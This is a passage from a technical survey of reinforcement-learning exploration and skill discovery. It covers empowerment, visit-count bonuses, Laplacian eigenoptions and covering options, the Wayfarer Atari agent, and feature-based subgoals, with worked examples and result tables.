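| BuilderBench | The positions of the cubes | Behind the cubes | Disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them |

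Once SEE had reached these places, its skills sent the robot, the ball or the cubes in different directions. When LatentGCE did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. Training took 500 million steps in the arena and 100 million with the gripper. SEE and LatentGCE had five runs each, and VIM had three.

Ji and colleagues wrote their own version of VIM and adapted LatentGCE because neither had complete public code. Their version of LatentGCE found the right states in two simple tests, a pendulum and a ball in a box, but their version of VIM did not. So VIM's failure on the harder tasks is weak evidence that task size was the problem, and LatentGCE is the more informative comparison.

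SEE also needed restrictions on its classifier. In AntSoccer, the agent's skills moved the ball through 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training. With a more flexible classifier, the figure was 280 and individual skills barely moved the ball. In the Ant task, the flexible classifier produced higher empowerment estimates but worse behaviour, because it could tell skills apart by tiny differences in the robot's state. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's input in the robot tasks to make these differences harder to use.

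### Control over things that don't matter

Suppose the robot can turn a dial on the kitchen wall to any of 16 settings, but the dial does nothing. The dial gives the robot log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. The robot gets only 2 bits from being able to open or close the study door and put the cup on the desk or leave it off. If it can't both set the dial and do these things in the study within its horizon, it will prefer to stand by the dial. Two such dials within reach would give it 8 bits.

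Klyubin and colleagues described a similar case in 2005. An animal living in complete darkness gains nothing from its eyes, so a drive for empowerment would favour losing them. But if the animal could produce a flash of light, the same drive would favour keeping both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash had no use. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that an agent may stay in a small area if it can switch among many states there.

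*The Geometry of Empowerment* examines when control is useful for a later task. In the favourable case, there are finitely many states and the rewards are random, with no state more likely than another to have a high reward. An agent that picks its best skill for each set of rewards then earns, on average, at least an amount proportional to the mutual information between its skills and their outcomes, so more empowerment raises this minimum.

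Even in this case, the more empowered state is not always the better one. One of the paper's examples compares a state with two reliable destinations to a state with three less reliable ones. Suppose the robot can reach either of two rooms with certainty from the hall. From the landing, it can aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the chosen room only 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. The hall has 1 bit of empowerment and the landing about 0.66. If the reward in each room is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the robot's best skill earns about 0.56 on average from the hall and 0.59 from the landing.

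Ji and colleagues also proved that the guarantee fails when tasks favour some states over others. A state can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless, as with the dial if no task depends on its setting. The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds. If the robot could hold its gripper at any of 1,000 distinguishable heights within a millimetre, it would have about 10 bits of empowerment, but a reward that changes smoothly with height would be almost the same at all of them.

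*Scaling Empowered Agents* addresses this problem by restricting which variables count as outcomes. In Craftax, the classifier's only input was the 12 numbers that describe the player's inventory. The policies still received the full observation, so the agent could see an enemy coming, but it got credit only for controlling what it carried. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would have a skill for lowering it. The agent still had a reason to stay alive, since it couldn't collect anything after dying.

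This restriction is a designer's judgement about what matters. Many of Craftax's achievements involve collecting or making an item, so counting only the inventory steers the agent towards them. Similarly, the robot went to the centre of the arena when all 42 variables counted, and to the ball when only the ball's position counted. Somebody had to choose the ball, much as a designer who writes subgoals by hand chooses which outcomes are worth pursuing.

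An agent might instead learn which variables to use. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that agents that maximise empowerment learn representations that leave out features irrelevant to control. This would help the coffee robot ignore traffic outside the window, but not the dial, which it controls perfectly.

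## Coverage: goals that take the agent to unvisited states

A coverage goal leads the coffee robot away from the useless dial on the kitchen wall. Once the robot has seen each of the dial's 16 settings a few hundred times, it must go elsewhere to find anything new, such as a room it has never entered. Agents can pursue coverage by counting their visits to each state and favouring the states they have visited least. They can also learn how states connect and build options that travel between the states that are farthest apart.

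### Counting visits

The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state s. On every visit it adds a bonus to the task's reward:

bonus = 1/√N(s).

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The error in an average of N noisy measurements shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about the state. Because the bonus is a reward, it also raises the values of states that lead to rarely visited ones, so the agent learns to reach them.

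Counting visits to each state works in a small grid, but a camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at 1. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a prediction error instead of a count. The agent trains one network to predict the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The error is high on unfamiliar images and falls on images like those the agent has already seen.

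### Practising rare goals

A goal-conditioned agent can pick a rarely reached state as its goal and practise getting there.

Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and colleagues, groups similar states into cells and remembers how it reached each one. It picks a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited, returns there directly, and then explores with random actions. An agent that acted randomly from the start would seldom get back to a distant cell. The earliest version returned by loading a saved copy of the game, which a physical robot can't do, but a later version used a goal-conditioned policy to return.

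Skew-Fit, by Pong and colleagues, learns a model of the states the agent has visited, adjusts it to make rare states more likely, and draws goals from the result. Suppose a robot has spent 90% of its time in the kitchen, 9% in the hall and 1% in the study. If Skew-Fit takes the square root of each share and rescales, about 70% of the goals will be in the kitchen, 22% in the hall and 7% in the study. The robot then spends more time in the study, and repeating the adjustment moves the goals towards an even spread.

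MEGA, by Pitis and colleagues, estimates the density of the goals the agent has achieved so far and picks one where the density is lowest. It excludes goals whose estimated value is so low that the current policy probably can't reach them.

All three methods choose goals from states like those the agent has already reached, so they are unlikely to set an impossible goal, such as being in London and Paris at once. They could also collect the varied states that EDL needs before it can learn skills that cover a maze. Deep skill graphs instead extend coverage by sending the agent towards randomly sampled states.

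### The noisy television

Suppose the study contains a television showing static. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, so the robot will almost certainly never see the same one twice. If it counts whole images, it earns a bonus of 1 at every step in front of the screen while the bonus for everything else shrinks, so it stays there. Sampling rare goals leads to the same problem, because each pattern of static counts as a goal the robot has achieved only once.

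A common remedy is to measure novelty only in features that help predict the agent's own actions. A network learns to predict which action came between two successive observations. The robot's position helps with this but the static does not, so the network can discard the static. Agent57, an Atari-playing agent from 2020, used features of this kind for part of its novelty measure.

The remedy is weaker if the robot has a remote control that switches the television to a random picture. The network has to compare the pictures before and after to predict whether the robot pressed the button, so training encourages it to keep information about them in its features.

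### How the graph Laplacian measures distance

Counts record where the agent has been but not how its surroundings fit together. A graph can record this, with a point for each state and a line between any two states that are one action apart. For a corridor of four tiles, the graph is a path with three lines. Its graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where D has each tile's number of neighbours on the diagonal and A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours:

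```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

An eigenvector of L gives each tile a value, chosen so that multiplying the whole list by L only rescales it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. One eigenvector gives every tile the same value and has an eigenvalue of 0. The next is about

(0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65),

with an eigenvalue of 0.59. If the squares of the values add up to 1, as they do here, the eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. No other list of that size with an average of 0 has a smaller sum. The values therefore change as gradually as possible along the corridor, and the tiles that are furthest apart get the most different values. In a whole flat, the same eigenvector would typically be highest in one remote corner and lowest in another.

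### Options that follow an eigenvector

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector e into an option, which they called an eigenoption. Its reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = e(s′) − e(s).

A robot that crosses the corridor from the fourth tile to the first earns rewards of 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38. If it turns back, it loses what it gained. The option ends where the robot can gain nothing more, here the first tile. Multiplying the eigenvector by −1 gives an option that takes the robot the other way. Unlike an attainment goal, which gives no reward until the agent arrives, an eigenoption rewards nearly every step in the right direction, so its policy is easy to learn.

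Later eigenvectors lead to shorter trips. The corridor's third eigenvector is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which produces one option for going to the nearer end and another for going to the middle.

To test exploration, Machado and his co-authors measured diffusion time in an open room, an I-shaped maze and the four-room grid. Diffusion time is the average number of random decisions an agent needs to get from one state to another. Adding only the first few eigenoptions increased it. A long option can undo dozens of single actions, so an agent that chooses at random among a few options keeps returning to where those options end. With enough eigenoptions, the agent explored far better than with single actions alone, and it collected the most reward with 64 eigenoptions.

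Options that led only to doorways increased diffusion time in the four-room grid, although Sutton and colleagues had found similar options excellent for planning. A planner can ignore an option that doesn't help, but a random explorer keeps choosing it and moving between rooms without reaching their corners.

In the 2017 paper, the researchers also tried the method on Atari games. They looked through all 1,024 options for each game and used an emulator to show the agent the result of each possible action one step ahead. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward, close to the scores of the best learning agents of the time.

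### Joining the two ends

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, used the same eigenvector to build shortcuts. Their covering options connect the state where the eigenvector is highest to the state where it is lowest, in both directions. In the corridor, this joins the two ends into a loop and raises the second eigenvalue of L from 0.59 to 2.

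An agent that has not yet found any reward moves more or less at random. Its expected cover time is the average number of decisions it needs to visit every state. Starting from one end of the corridor, a random walk needs an average of 9 decisions to visit all four tiles, and on the loop it needs 6. The shortcut takes three moves, but it passes through the middle tiles, so even counting every move, the average falls from 9 to 4.5 moves.

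For a large graph of n states, an upper bound on the expected cover time is approximately

n² ln n / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a version of the Laplacian that adjusts for each state's number of neighbours. In the corridor, this version's eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 1, which halves the bound. A low λ₂ means that the graph has parts with few connections between them, and a random walk tends to stay in one part for a long time. A shortcut gives it another way out.

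The method adds one pair of options, recalculates the eigenvector for the new graph, and repeats. This lowers the bound on cover time but not necessarily the cover time itself, because an extra connection can occasionally slow a random walk. The method also stalls when the second and third eigenvalues are equal, as in the four-tile loop. Jinnai and colleagues proved that no single further option can then raise λ₂.

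On the four-room grid, eight covering options cut the expected cover time from 1,095 to 672, and eigenoptions that could each start in only one state cut it to 696. In these tests, the agent had the complete graph in advance. In another test, agents built their options while learning and reliably found the goal in a large maze, while an agent with only single actions never found it.

### Learning the graph from experience

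The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, lets an agent that starts without a map learn much of the same information as it explores. The entry Ψ(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted. Suppose the robot starts at the first corridor tile, moves left or right at random, and stays put when it bumps into an end wall. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted visits to the four tiles are about 3.97, 2.63, 1.87 and 1.53. Two tiles on opposite sides of a long wall would have very different entries, even though they are close together on a floor plan.

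The agent can learn these numbers with the same temporal-difference updates it uses to learn values, counting visits instead of rewards. In the corridor, the resulting table has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian, with their eigenvalues in reverse order, so the slowest-changing eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues.

*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) compares eigenoptions with covering options. Eigenoptions could start in almost any state, as in their original design. On the four-room grid, four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they did no harm in any of ten tasks. Covering options did not help in any of the ten. Each was available in only one state, and an agent in that state still had to pick it over the single actions.

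The difference grew when the agent had to estimate the successor representation from its own experience. Eigenoptions still worked well, but covering options increased the average diffusion time, so their good theoretical bound did not lead to better exploration in practice. The agent rarely used the first shortcut, so the next round of discovery often produced nearly the same one again.

In *Discovering Options That Minimize Average Planning Time*, Ivanov, Bagaria and Konidaris (2025) object to the random walk itself as "overly pessimistic". Their average options minimise the mean distance between all pairs of states. On the four-room grid, these options connect the centres of the rooms, whereas the other two methods connect corners. They led to faster planning than either method in tests on four small puzzles and two simulated robots. But planning requires a map, and an agent without one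 benefits more from options that reach the corners, because it is least likely to get there by chance.

### From tables to pixels

Machado's *Representation-driven Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* describes these methods as a cycle in which the agent explores, learns a representation from what it has seen, derives options from the representation, and uses them to explore further. When the agent's observations are images, it can't list every state or calculate eigenvectors exactly, so a neural network has to approximate the eigenvectors.

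Klissarov and Machado (2023) built such an agent, DCEO, in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*. Its network turns an image into a short list of values. Training penalises changes in these values between successive observations, and also makes each value vary in its own way so that they don't all capture the same thing. When the agent explores, it sometimes runs a randomly chosen option, which lasts ten steps on average.

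DCEO matched or beat several exploration methods in image-based mazes, including random network distillation and a 1/√N bonus with exact visit counts. Its lead was largest in a task where the agent had to break through a wall, take a key and leave by a door several rooms away. It also adapted faster after the experimenters moved the start and the goal, even when they also closed most of the passages between rooms. Some of its options were still useful after the change, while the count-based agent got little guidance from its record of past visits.

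In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DCEO reached 2,500 points in a few million steps. Random network distillation took about 200 million steps to surpass that score, though Klissarov and Machado lacked the resources to run DCEO for longer and see where its score would level off.

### Wayfarer

DCEO used its options only for exploration. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, went further with Wayfarer, an agent that also learns what each option is worth in the task. Wayfarer consists of three neural networks:

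- The representation network takes the screen as input and outputs six values, which approximate the first six eigenvectors. The constant one is of no use, which leaves five.
- The skill network learns two options for each of the five, one that raises the value and one that lowers it. The reward is the change in the value over three steps.
- The main network learns from the game's score how much each of the 10 options and 18 joystick actions is worth, and the agent picks whichever has the highest estimate.

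An option has a 20% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. All three networks learn at the same time from the same stored experience.

The options keep changing as the representation improves, so an option that once earned points may later do something else. Wayfarer therefore also learns from the single actions taken while an option runs. If an option leads to a reward, the agent can learn to repeat the same moves without the option. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent preferred options shortly after it found a new room, and single actions once the room was familiar.

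### Timers and traffic

Laplacian-based methods have little trouble with static, because static changes at every step and training favours values that change slowly. Slow changes outside the agent's control are more of a problem. If the screen shows a countdown timer, the slowest eigenvector may track the timer. An option trained to increase this value then receives the same reward whatever the agent does, so it learns nothing.

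Wayfarer handles this by learning features that predict the agent's actions. The early layers of its representation network also feed a second output, which is trained to identify the first action the agent took between two screens a few steps apart. This training encourages the network to keep information about what the agent controls.

Without this extra training, the slowest eigenvector in *Freeway* followed the two slowest cars. With it, the eigenvector followed the chicken's height on the screen, which is the only thing the player controls. The main network has separate layers, so the agent can still consider the cars when deciding when to cross.

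The extra training makes the network more likely to leave out what the agent can't affect, but doesn't guarantee it. It also wouldn't make the network leave out the dial on the kitchen wall. Turning the dial is one of the robot's actions, so the dial's position helps to predict what the robot did.

### Scores on ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that the developers of Agent57 had singled out for slow progress. Each run lasted 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, with the same settings for every game. The comparison included Rainbow and IQN, which learn action values much as Wayfarer's main network does, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises on imagined experience. These are the average scores over the last tenth of training:

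| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
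| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |

Wayfarer had the highest score of the four agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, where the player has to travel a long way between rewards. It did badly in *Beam Rider*, a shooting game where exploration matters less. In *Skiing* it did much worse than an agent that presses buttons at random, which scores about −17,098.

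Wayfarer has the highest median score over the ten games, but DreamerV3 has the highest mean. Researchers often rescale Atari scores so that random play counts as 0 and the human reference as 1. On that scale, the medians are 0.69 for Wayfarer, 0.40 for DreamerV3, 0.23 for IQN and 0.13 for Rainbow. The means are much closer, at 0.54, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.48 respectively. Without *Skiing*, Wayfarer's mean would be 0.71.

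Wayfarer played under somewhat harder conditions than Rainbow and IQN. Its games randomly repeated some of its actions, it had to choose among all 18 joystick actions even where most were useless, and it received no signal when it lost a life. It also played a single copy of each game, while DreamerV3 gathered experience from several copies at once. In 2020, Agent57 had already beaten the human reference in all ten games, but it used many parallel copies and far more experience.

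Wayfarer's learning also levelled off early in some games. Lintunen and Machado suspected that its networks were becoming slower to change. When they corrected for this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average score rose above 7,000.

### What Wayfarer's options contributed

A strong score could come from components of Wayfarer other than its options, so Lintunen and Machado removed parts of the agent and retrained it for 100 million frames, three times per game. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, and its mean score was 1.21 times as high. Performance also fell when they removed the action-predicting features.

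Another version used options only for exploration, as DCEO does. It did about as well as the full agent in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall. The two versions also differed in how they explored with single actions. When both explored in the same way, learning the options' values improved results only slightly. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that the options help exploration than that they help the agent work out which decisions earned a reward.

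Individual options could carry out long stretches of a game. In *Private Eye*, where a detective drives around a city, one option had learned after 6% of the training to travel to a gun that the player needs for the case. The trip takes about 600 correct single actions. However, the researchers had switched off the rule that ends options at random. With the rule on, the agent would have to choose the same option about 120 times in a row to make the trip.

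Options from the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* also worked in rooms the agent had never seen. One moved right and climbed down ladders, another moved left along ropes, and both avoided deadly skulls. In *Pitfall!*, the agent learned options that crossed dangerous ground and travelled through tunnels, but reaching new places never raised its average score above zero.

### Worlds too large to cover

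Even perfect exploration can't cover a large world. The flat with 20 movable objects had more than a million arrangements, and with 40 it would have about 1.1 trillion. A robot that produced a new arrangement every second would need about 35,000 years to see them all, and almost none would bring the cup closer to the desk. A 1/√N bonus would reward each new arrangement as much as the first.

Laplacian methods avoid part of this problem because they keep only the few slowest eigenvectors. Wayfarer's ten options aim only for the extremes of five large-scale patterns, not for every state. But the features that change most slowly may not be the ones that matter. If the hardest thing to move in the flat is a heavy wardrobe, the slowest eigenvector may describe the wardrobe's position, and the robot will learn to push it back and forth. Another response is to identify the few features that made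 a state novel and build a goal from those alone.

Novel Exploration via Orthogonality (Theophilou and Şimşek, 2025) adds visit counts to a modified Laplacian so that its options lead towards less familiar states. This helps an agent avoid repeating trips between states it knows well, but the method still treats all unfamiliar states alike.

Reward can narrow the search further. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) studied the default representation, which is related to the successor representation but also accounts for rewards and penalties along the way. It treats a room behind a dangerous staircase as further away than a room the same number of steps down a safe corridor, and options built from it can avoid the staircase. Wayfarer keeps reward out of its representation and uses it only to choose among finished options, so it can discover options before it has scored any points, when a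 reward-aware representation would have no rewards to use.

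## Goals defined by whole states and goals defined by a few features

When the coffee robot picks up the cup for the first time, it has found something worth practising. Many discovery methods would store the robot's whole state at that moment and reward it for returning to that state. But the state also includes a half-open study door and a chair pulled out from the table. The robot could learn to grasp the cup perfectly and still fail to reach the goal because somebody had pushed the chair in.

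In September 2026, in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria and colleagues called this objective state-reaching and argued that most option-discovery methods share it, whichever heuristic they use. For example, FeUdal Networks compare whole states in a learned feature space, and deep skill graphs use a small region around a target state as the goal. DIAYN's discriminator receives every state variable as input unless a designer restricts it, and Go-Explore returns to cells that group similar-looking images.

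Suppose a state has ten features, each either true or false, and every combination is equally common:

| The goal specifies | Number of such goals | Share of states that satisfy each |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Two features | 180 | 1 in 4 |
| One feature | 20 | 1 in 2 |

An agent whose goals are whole states succeeds at each one much less often than an agent whose goals specify only a few features. In a large world, it may never be able to repeat a state exactly. Klissarov and colleagues count the reuse of skills in new situations among the main benefits of options, but an option for recreating one particular kitchen scene is of little use in any other scene.

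However, if each of the ten features can be true, false or ignored, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible goals, and the agent has to find the useful ones.

### Rewarding a change instead of a destination

One way to avoid whole-state goals is to define a skill by how it changes the state. *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control* (Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) observed that the skills learned by Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) tend to become fixed destinations instead, even though VIC's predictor infers the option Ω from both the starting state s₀ and the final state s_f. If each skill always ends in its own place, the final state is enough to identify the skill, so the predictor can ignore the starting state and the agent gains nothing by learning skills that depend on it.

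Their method, Relative VIC, adds a second predictor that sees only the final state. The reward is the difference between the two predictors' probabilities for the skill in use:

r = q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − q_abs(Ω | s_f).

Suppose four rooms form a ring and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. If each skill leads to its own room, both predictors can identify the skill with certainty, and the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If the skills instead move the robot zero, one, two or three rooms clockwise, the predictor given the start and end rooms can still identify the skill, but the one given only the end room has a one-in-four chance. The reward is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

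Baumli and colleagues trained 16 skills with each method, using only images. On a simulated arm with two joints, each VIC skill moved the arm to one final position from every start, while each Relative VIC skill rotated the joints by a certain amount, wherever they began. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, VIC's skills mostly divided up the top of the first screen, and often did nothing when the researchers placed the player at the bottom. Relative VIC's skills moved the player in roughly consistent directions in both areas.

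The researchers then froze the skills and let a new high-level policy choose between them and single actions in six Atari games, with three runs per game. Results were mixed, but in most of the games the agent with Relative VIC's skills learned faster than agents with VIC's skills or with single actions alone.

Every Relative VIC skill is available in every state and lasts for a fixed number of steps, even where the skill makes no sense. The reward also doesn't identify which features matter, so turning a dial three notches is as good a relative skill as any other. Some useful outcomes are specific end states. For example, a cup should end up on the desk wherever it started, but the second predictor would penalise a skill that always left it there.

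### One option for each feature

A goal can specify where an agent should end up without describing the whole state. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposed learning a separate option for each chosen feature. The agent sets a subtask, learns an option that solves it, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model. The method is called STOMP, short for subtask, option, model and planning.

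The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, v(s) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(s). While an option for feature i runs, it collects the task's ordinary rewards. When it stops in state s, it also receives

zᵢ(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s),

where w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that the weight wᵢ takes over time. The second term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is present.

Suppose xᵢ is 1 when the cup is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. Nobody wants coffee now, so the feature's weight is only 0.1, but it has been as high as 0.8. If a state in which the robot holds the cup has an estimated value of 0.3, stopping there is worth 0.3 + (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.0. The robot therefore learns to fetch the cup before anybody asks for it. If the weight never changed, a separate option would not help with planning, because the robot could learn the feature's value once and keep it.

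Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway cell. The shortest route to the hallway crossed an area where each step lost the agent 1 point. With a bonus weight of 1, the option for reaching the hallway went around this area. With a weight of 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties and the option went straight through. Planning with the option that went around the area was much faster than planning with single actions alone, while an option trained only to find the shortest path made planning slower.

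In a four-room version, planning was fastest with STOMP's options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and options from option-critic. A planner with only single actions started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimate of the starting state's value than any planner with options, though the difference may not be meaningful.

These results support taking the task's reward into account on the way to a subgoal. They are weak evidence for feature goals, because each feature in the experiments stood for a single grid cell, so reaching a feature was the same as reaching a whole state. Sutton and colleagues call feature attainment the "most unproved" of the paper's ideas.

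STOMP also needs a source of features. In *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Sutton added feature construction as a first step. Even with good features, an agent with one option per feature has no option for a goal such as "the cup is in the gripper and the robot is in the study" unless that combination is itself a feature. Proto-goal methods can combine features the agent has already mastered.

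### Finding the features that made a state new

The method in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* uses novelty to choose the features. A neural network estimates a bonus close to 1/√N for each image, and the agent repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses an option, favouring those that lead to reward or to places worth exploring, and excluding or giving less weight to those unlikely to succeed from where it is. If it reaches the option's subgoal, it explores from there.
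2. It looks for a spike, meaning a state whose novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average.
3. It picks one or more dull states from the same stretch of experience, each with novelty at least one standard deviation below that of the new state.
4. It divides the new image into candidate features, such as objects, and works out which of them account for the difference in novelty.
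5. It creates a subgoal that checks only those features, and trains an option to reach it.

The simplest way to carry out the fourth step is substitution. The agent replaces one feature of the new state with its counterpart from a dull state and measures how far novelty falls. For the robot that has just picked up the cup, the results might be:

| Feature replaced | Novelty | Drop |
|---|---|---|
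| None | 0.90 | – |
| Gripper | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Study door | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Chair | 0.88 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.1, which Bagaria and colleagues used in two of their three environments, the new subgoal depends only on the gripper. It is met whenever the gripper looks as it did when holding the cup, wherever the door and chair are.

Substitution can fail when features overlap in their effects. Suppose the robot enters the study for the first time and sees an unfamiliar desk and an unfamiliar bookcase, either of which is enough to raise novelty by 0.7. Replacing only one of them leaves novelty unchanged because the other is still there, so the agent would conclude that neither matters.

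Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this problem by adding the features in every possible order. For k features, the Shapley value of feature i is

ψᵢ = (1/k!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where the sum runs over all k! orders, B is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v is the rise in novelty when only the features in the set have their new appearance. The desk adds 0.7 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The bookcase also gets 0.35.

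An exact calculation for 20 features would require computing the novelty of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Bagaria and colleagues therefore use DeepSHAP, which approximates the values by working backwards through the novelty network and assigns a share to every pixel. The agent averages the shares within each feature and keeps the features that score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

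The subgoal starts with a single positive example, the novel state itself. The agent can't learn from that one image which differences don't matter, so it has to get this information from the selection of features.

### Three tests with sparse rewards

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in three environments where the agent sees only images. In KeyCorridor, it has to search a set of rooms, pick up a key and unlock a door. In VisualTaxi, it collects a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid and drives to one of eight destinations. Both give a reward only when the whole task is complete. The third is *Montezuma's Revenge*.

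They compared their agent with three others, using five runs each:

- R2D2, a standard deep reinforcement learner that explores with occasional random actions;
- an agent without options that seeks novelty, using the same kind of novelty estimate as the new method;
- Pixel Equality, which discovers subgoals in the same way as the new method but requires the entire image to match.

The agent with feature-based subgoals had the best final score in all three environments. Pixel Equality did better than the novelty-seeking agent in KeyCorridor but worse in the other two, so options with poorly chosen subgoals were sometimes worse than no options.

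The comparison with Pixel Equality mixes two effects, because an agent whose subgoals are hard to reach also discovers fewer good ones: it explores for new subgoals only after reaching an old one. To separate these effects, the researchers collected a fixed set of novel states from *Montezuma's Revenge* in advance and had each method build its subgoals from that set. Over four runs, the agent with feature-based subgoals finished with about 1,100 points and Pixel Equality with 0.

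This shows that the choice of features matters even when both agents start from the same discoveries. But Pixel Equality is an extreme form of state-reaching. Two images match only if their squared differences, summed over all pixels, total less than 0.01, so a change in the score or the position of a skull can prevent a match. The experiments did not include Go-Explore's cells or learned measures of similarity, which tolerate small differences.

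A score of 1,100 is also modest for *Montezuma's Revenge*. Wayfarer, whose options have no target state, averaged almost four times as much, though under different training conditions. The fixed-subgoal test is therefore better evidence about how to define a subgoal than about how to score well in the game.

The subgoals applied in more than one situation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the median subgoal matched about 71 states. One required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, and was met in several rooms with different layouts and enemies. In KeyCorridor, one subgoal was to enter the locked room with the ball in it, wherever the key was. Another required the agent to be in a particular room while the key was in the hallway. The number of options in *Montezuma's Revenge* grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200, partly because the agent skipped a novel state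 if an existing subgoal already matched a state close to it in time.

Other subgoals were oddly specific, such as picking up a key with exactly one life left. That combination may well have been new to the agent, but the number of lives doesn't affect how to pick up a key, so what makes a state novel may not be useful.

### Problems with the chosen features

The method depends on outside vision tools to divide an image into features. In the two simpler environments, the agent traced the outlines of shapes against a fixed background. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it used the Segment Anything Model, a network already trained to separate objects in images. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that both tools are biased towards objects. An agent using them may therefore miss features without an outline, such as speed or balance. The researchers suggest that a network trained to separate features by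 itself could eventually replace these tools.

A robot can also receive its goal as an outline of an object. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a black-and-white mask marks the target object in each camera image. The mask doesn't specify what kind of object the target is, which helps the robot generalise to new objects. But this method assumes the target has already been chosen.

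A goal that ignores a feature also lets the agent change it. A robot whose subgoal depends only on the gripper can sweep a stack of plates off the table to reach the cup. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) addresses this by rewarding each skill for controlling its target variables and penalising changes to the others. The plates then only need to stay where they were when the skill began, whereas a whole-state goal would require them to be where they were in some earlier state.

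Colaço Carr and colleagues added this reward to VIC, DIAYN and LSD. Chains of the resulting skills reached about three times as many distinct states as chains of skills learned without it. For example, a robot could use one skill to pick up a wrench and then another to pick up a hammer without dropping the wrench. However, the method needs a state already divided into variables, so it could not start from the images that Bagaria and colleagues used.

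Some subgoals in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* also depended on things the agent could not control, such as moving enemies. If a skull crosses the left side of the screen during a spike in novelty, "skull on the left" may become a subgoal. The agent can then reach it just by waiting for the skull to return. Bagaria and colleagues suggest filtering out such subgoals by testing whether the agent can control them.

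## Testing whether a goal can be reached and controlled

In 2023, Bagaria and Schaul proposed a test that detects goals such as "skull on the left", which come about whatever the agent does. The agent estimates how likely a goal is to come about if it tries to achieve the goal and if it tries to prevent it. If the two estimates are the same, the agent has nothing to learn from practising that goal. This test is one of three filters in a method that starts with a very long list of candidate goals, discards the implausible ones, and chooses among the rest by novelty and reward.

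### Proto-goals

Each candidate is a proto-goal, a feature of a single transition written b(s, a, s′), which is 1 if the feature holds and 0 otherwise. The agent turns a proto-goal into an attainment goal by adding a discount factor, which sets how quickly the agent should reach the goal. The agent achieves the goal when b is 1.

A designer has to supply the list of proto-goals but doesn't need to know which of them are useful, or even possible. Bagaria and Schaul suggest using whatever stands out in the agent's observations, such as the counters on a game's screen, the items in a player's inventory, sound effects, or the properties of objects near a robot. In a game that describes events in words, each word that might appear can have its own proto-goal.

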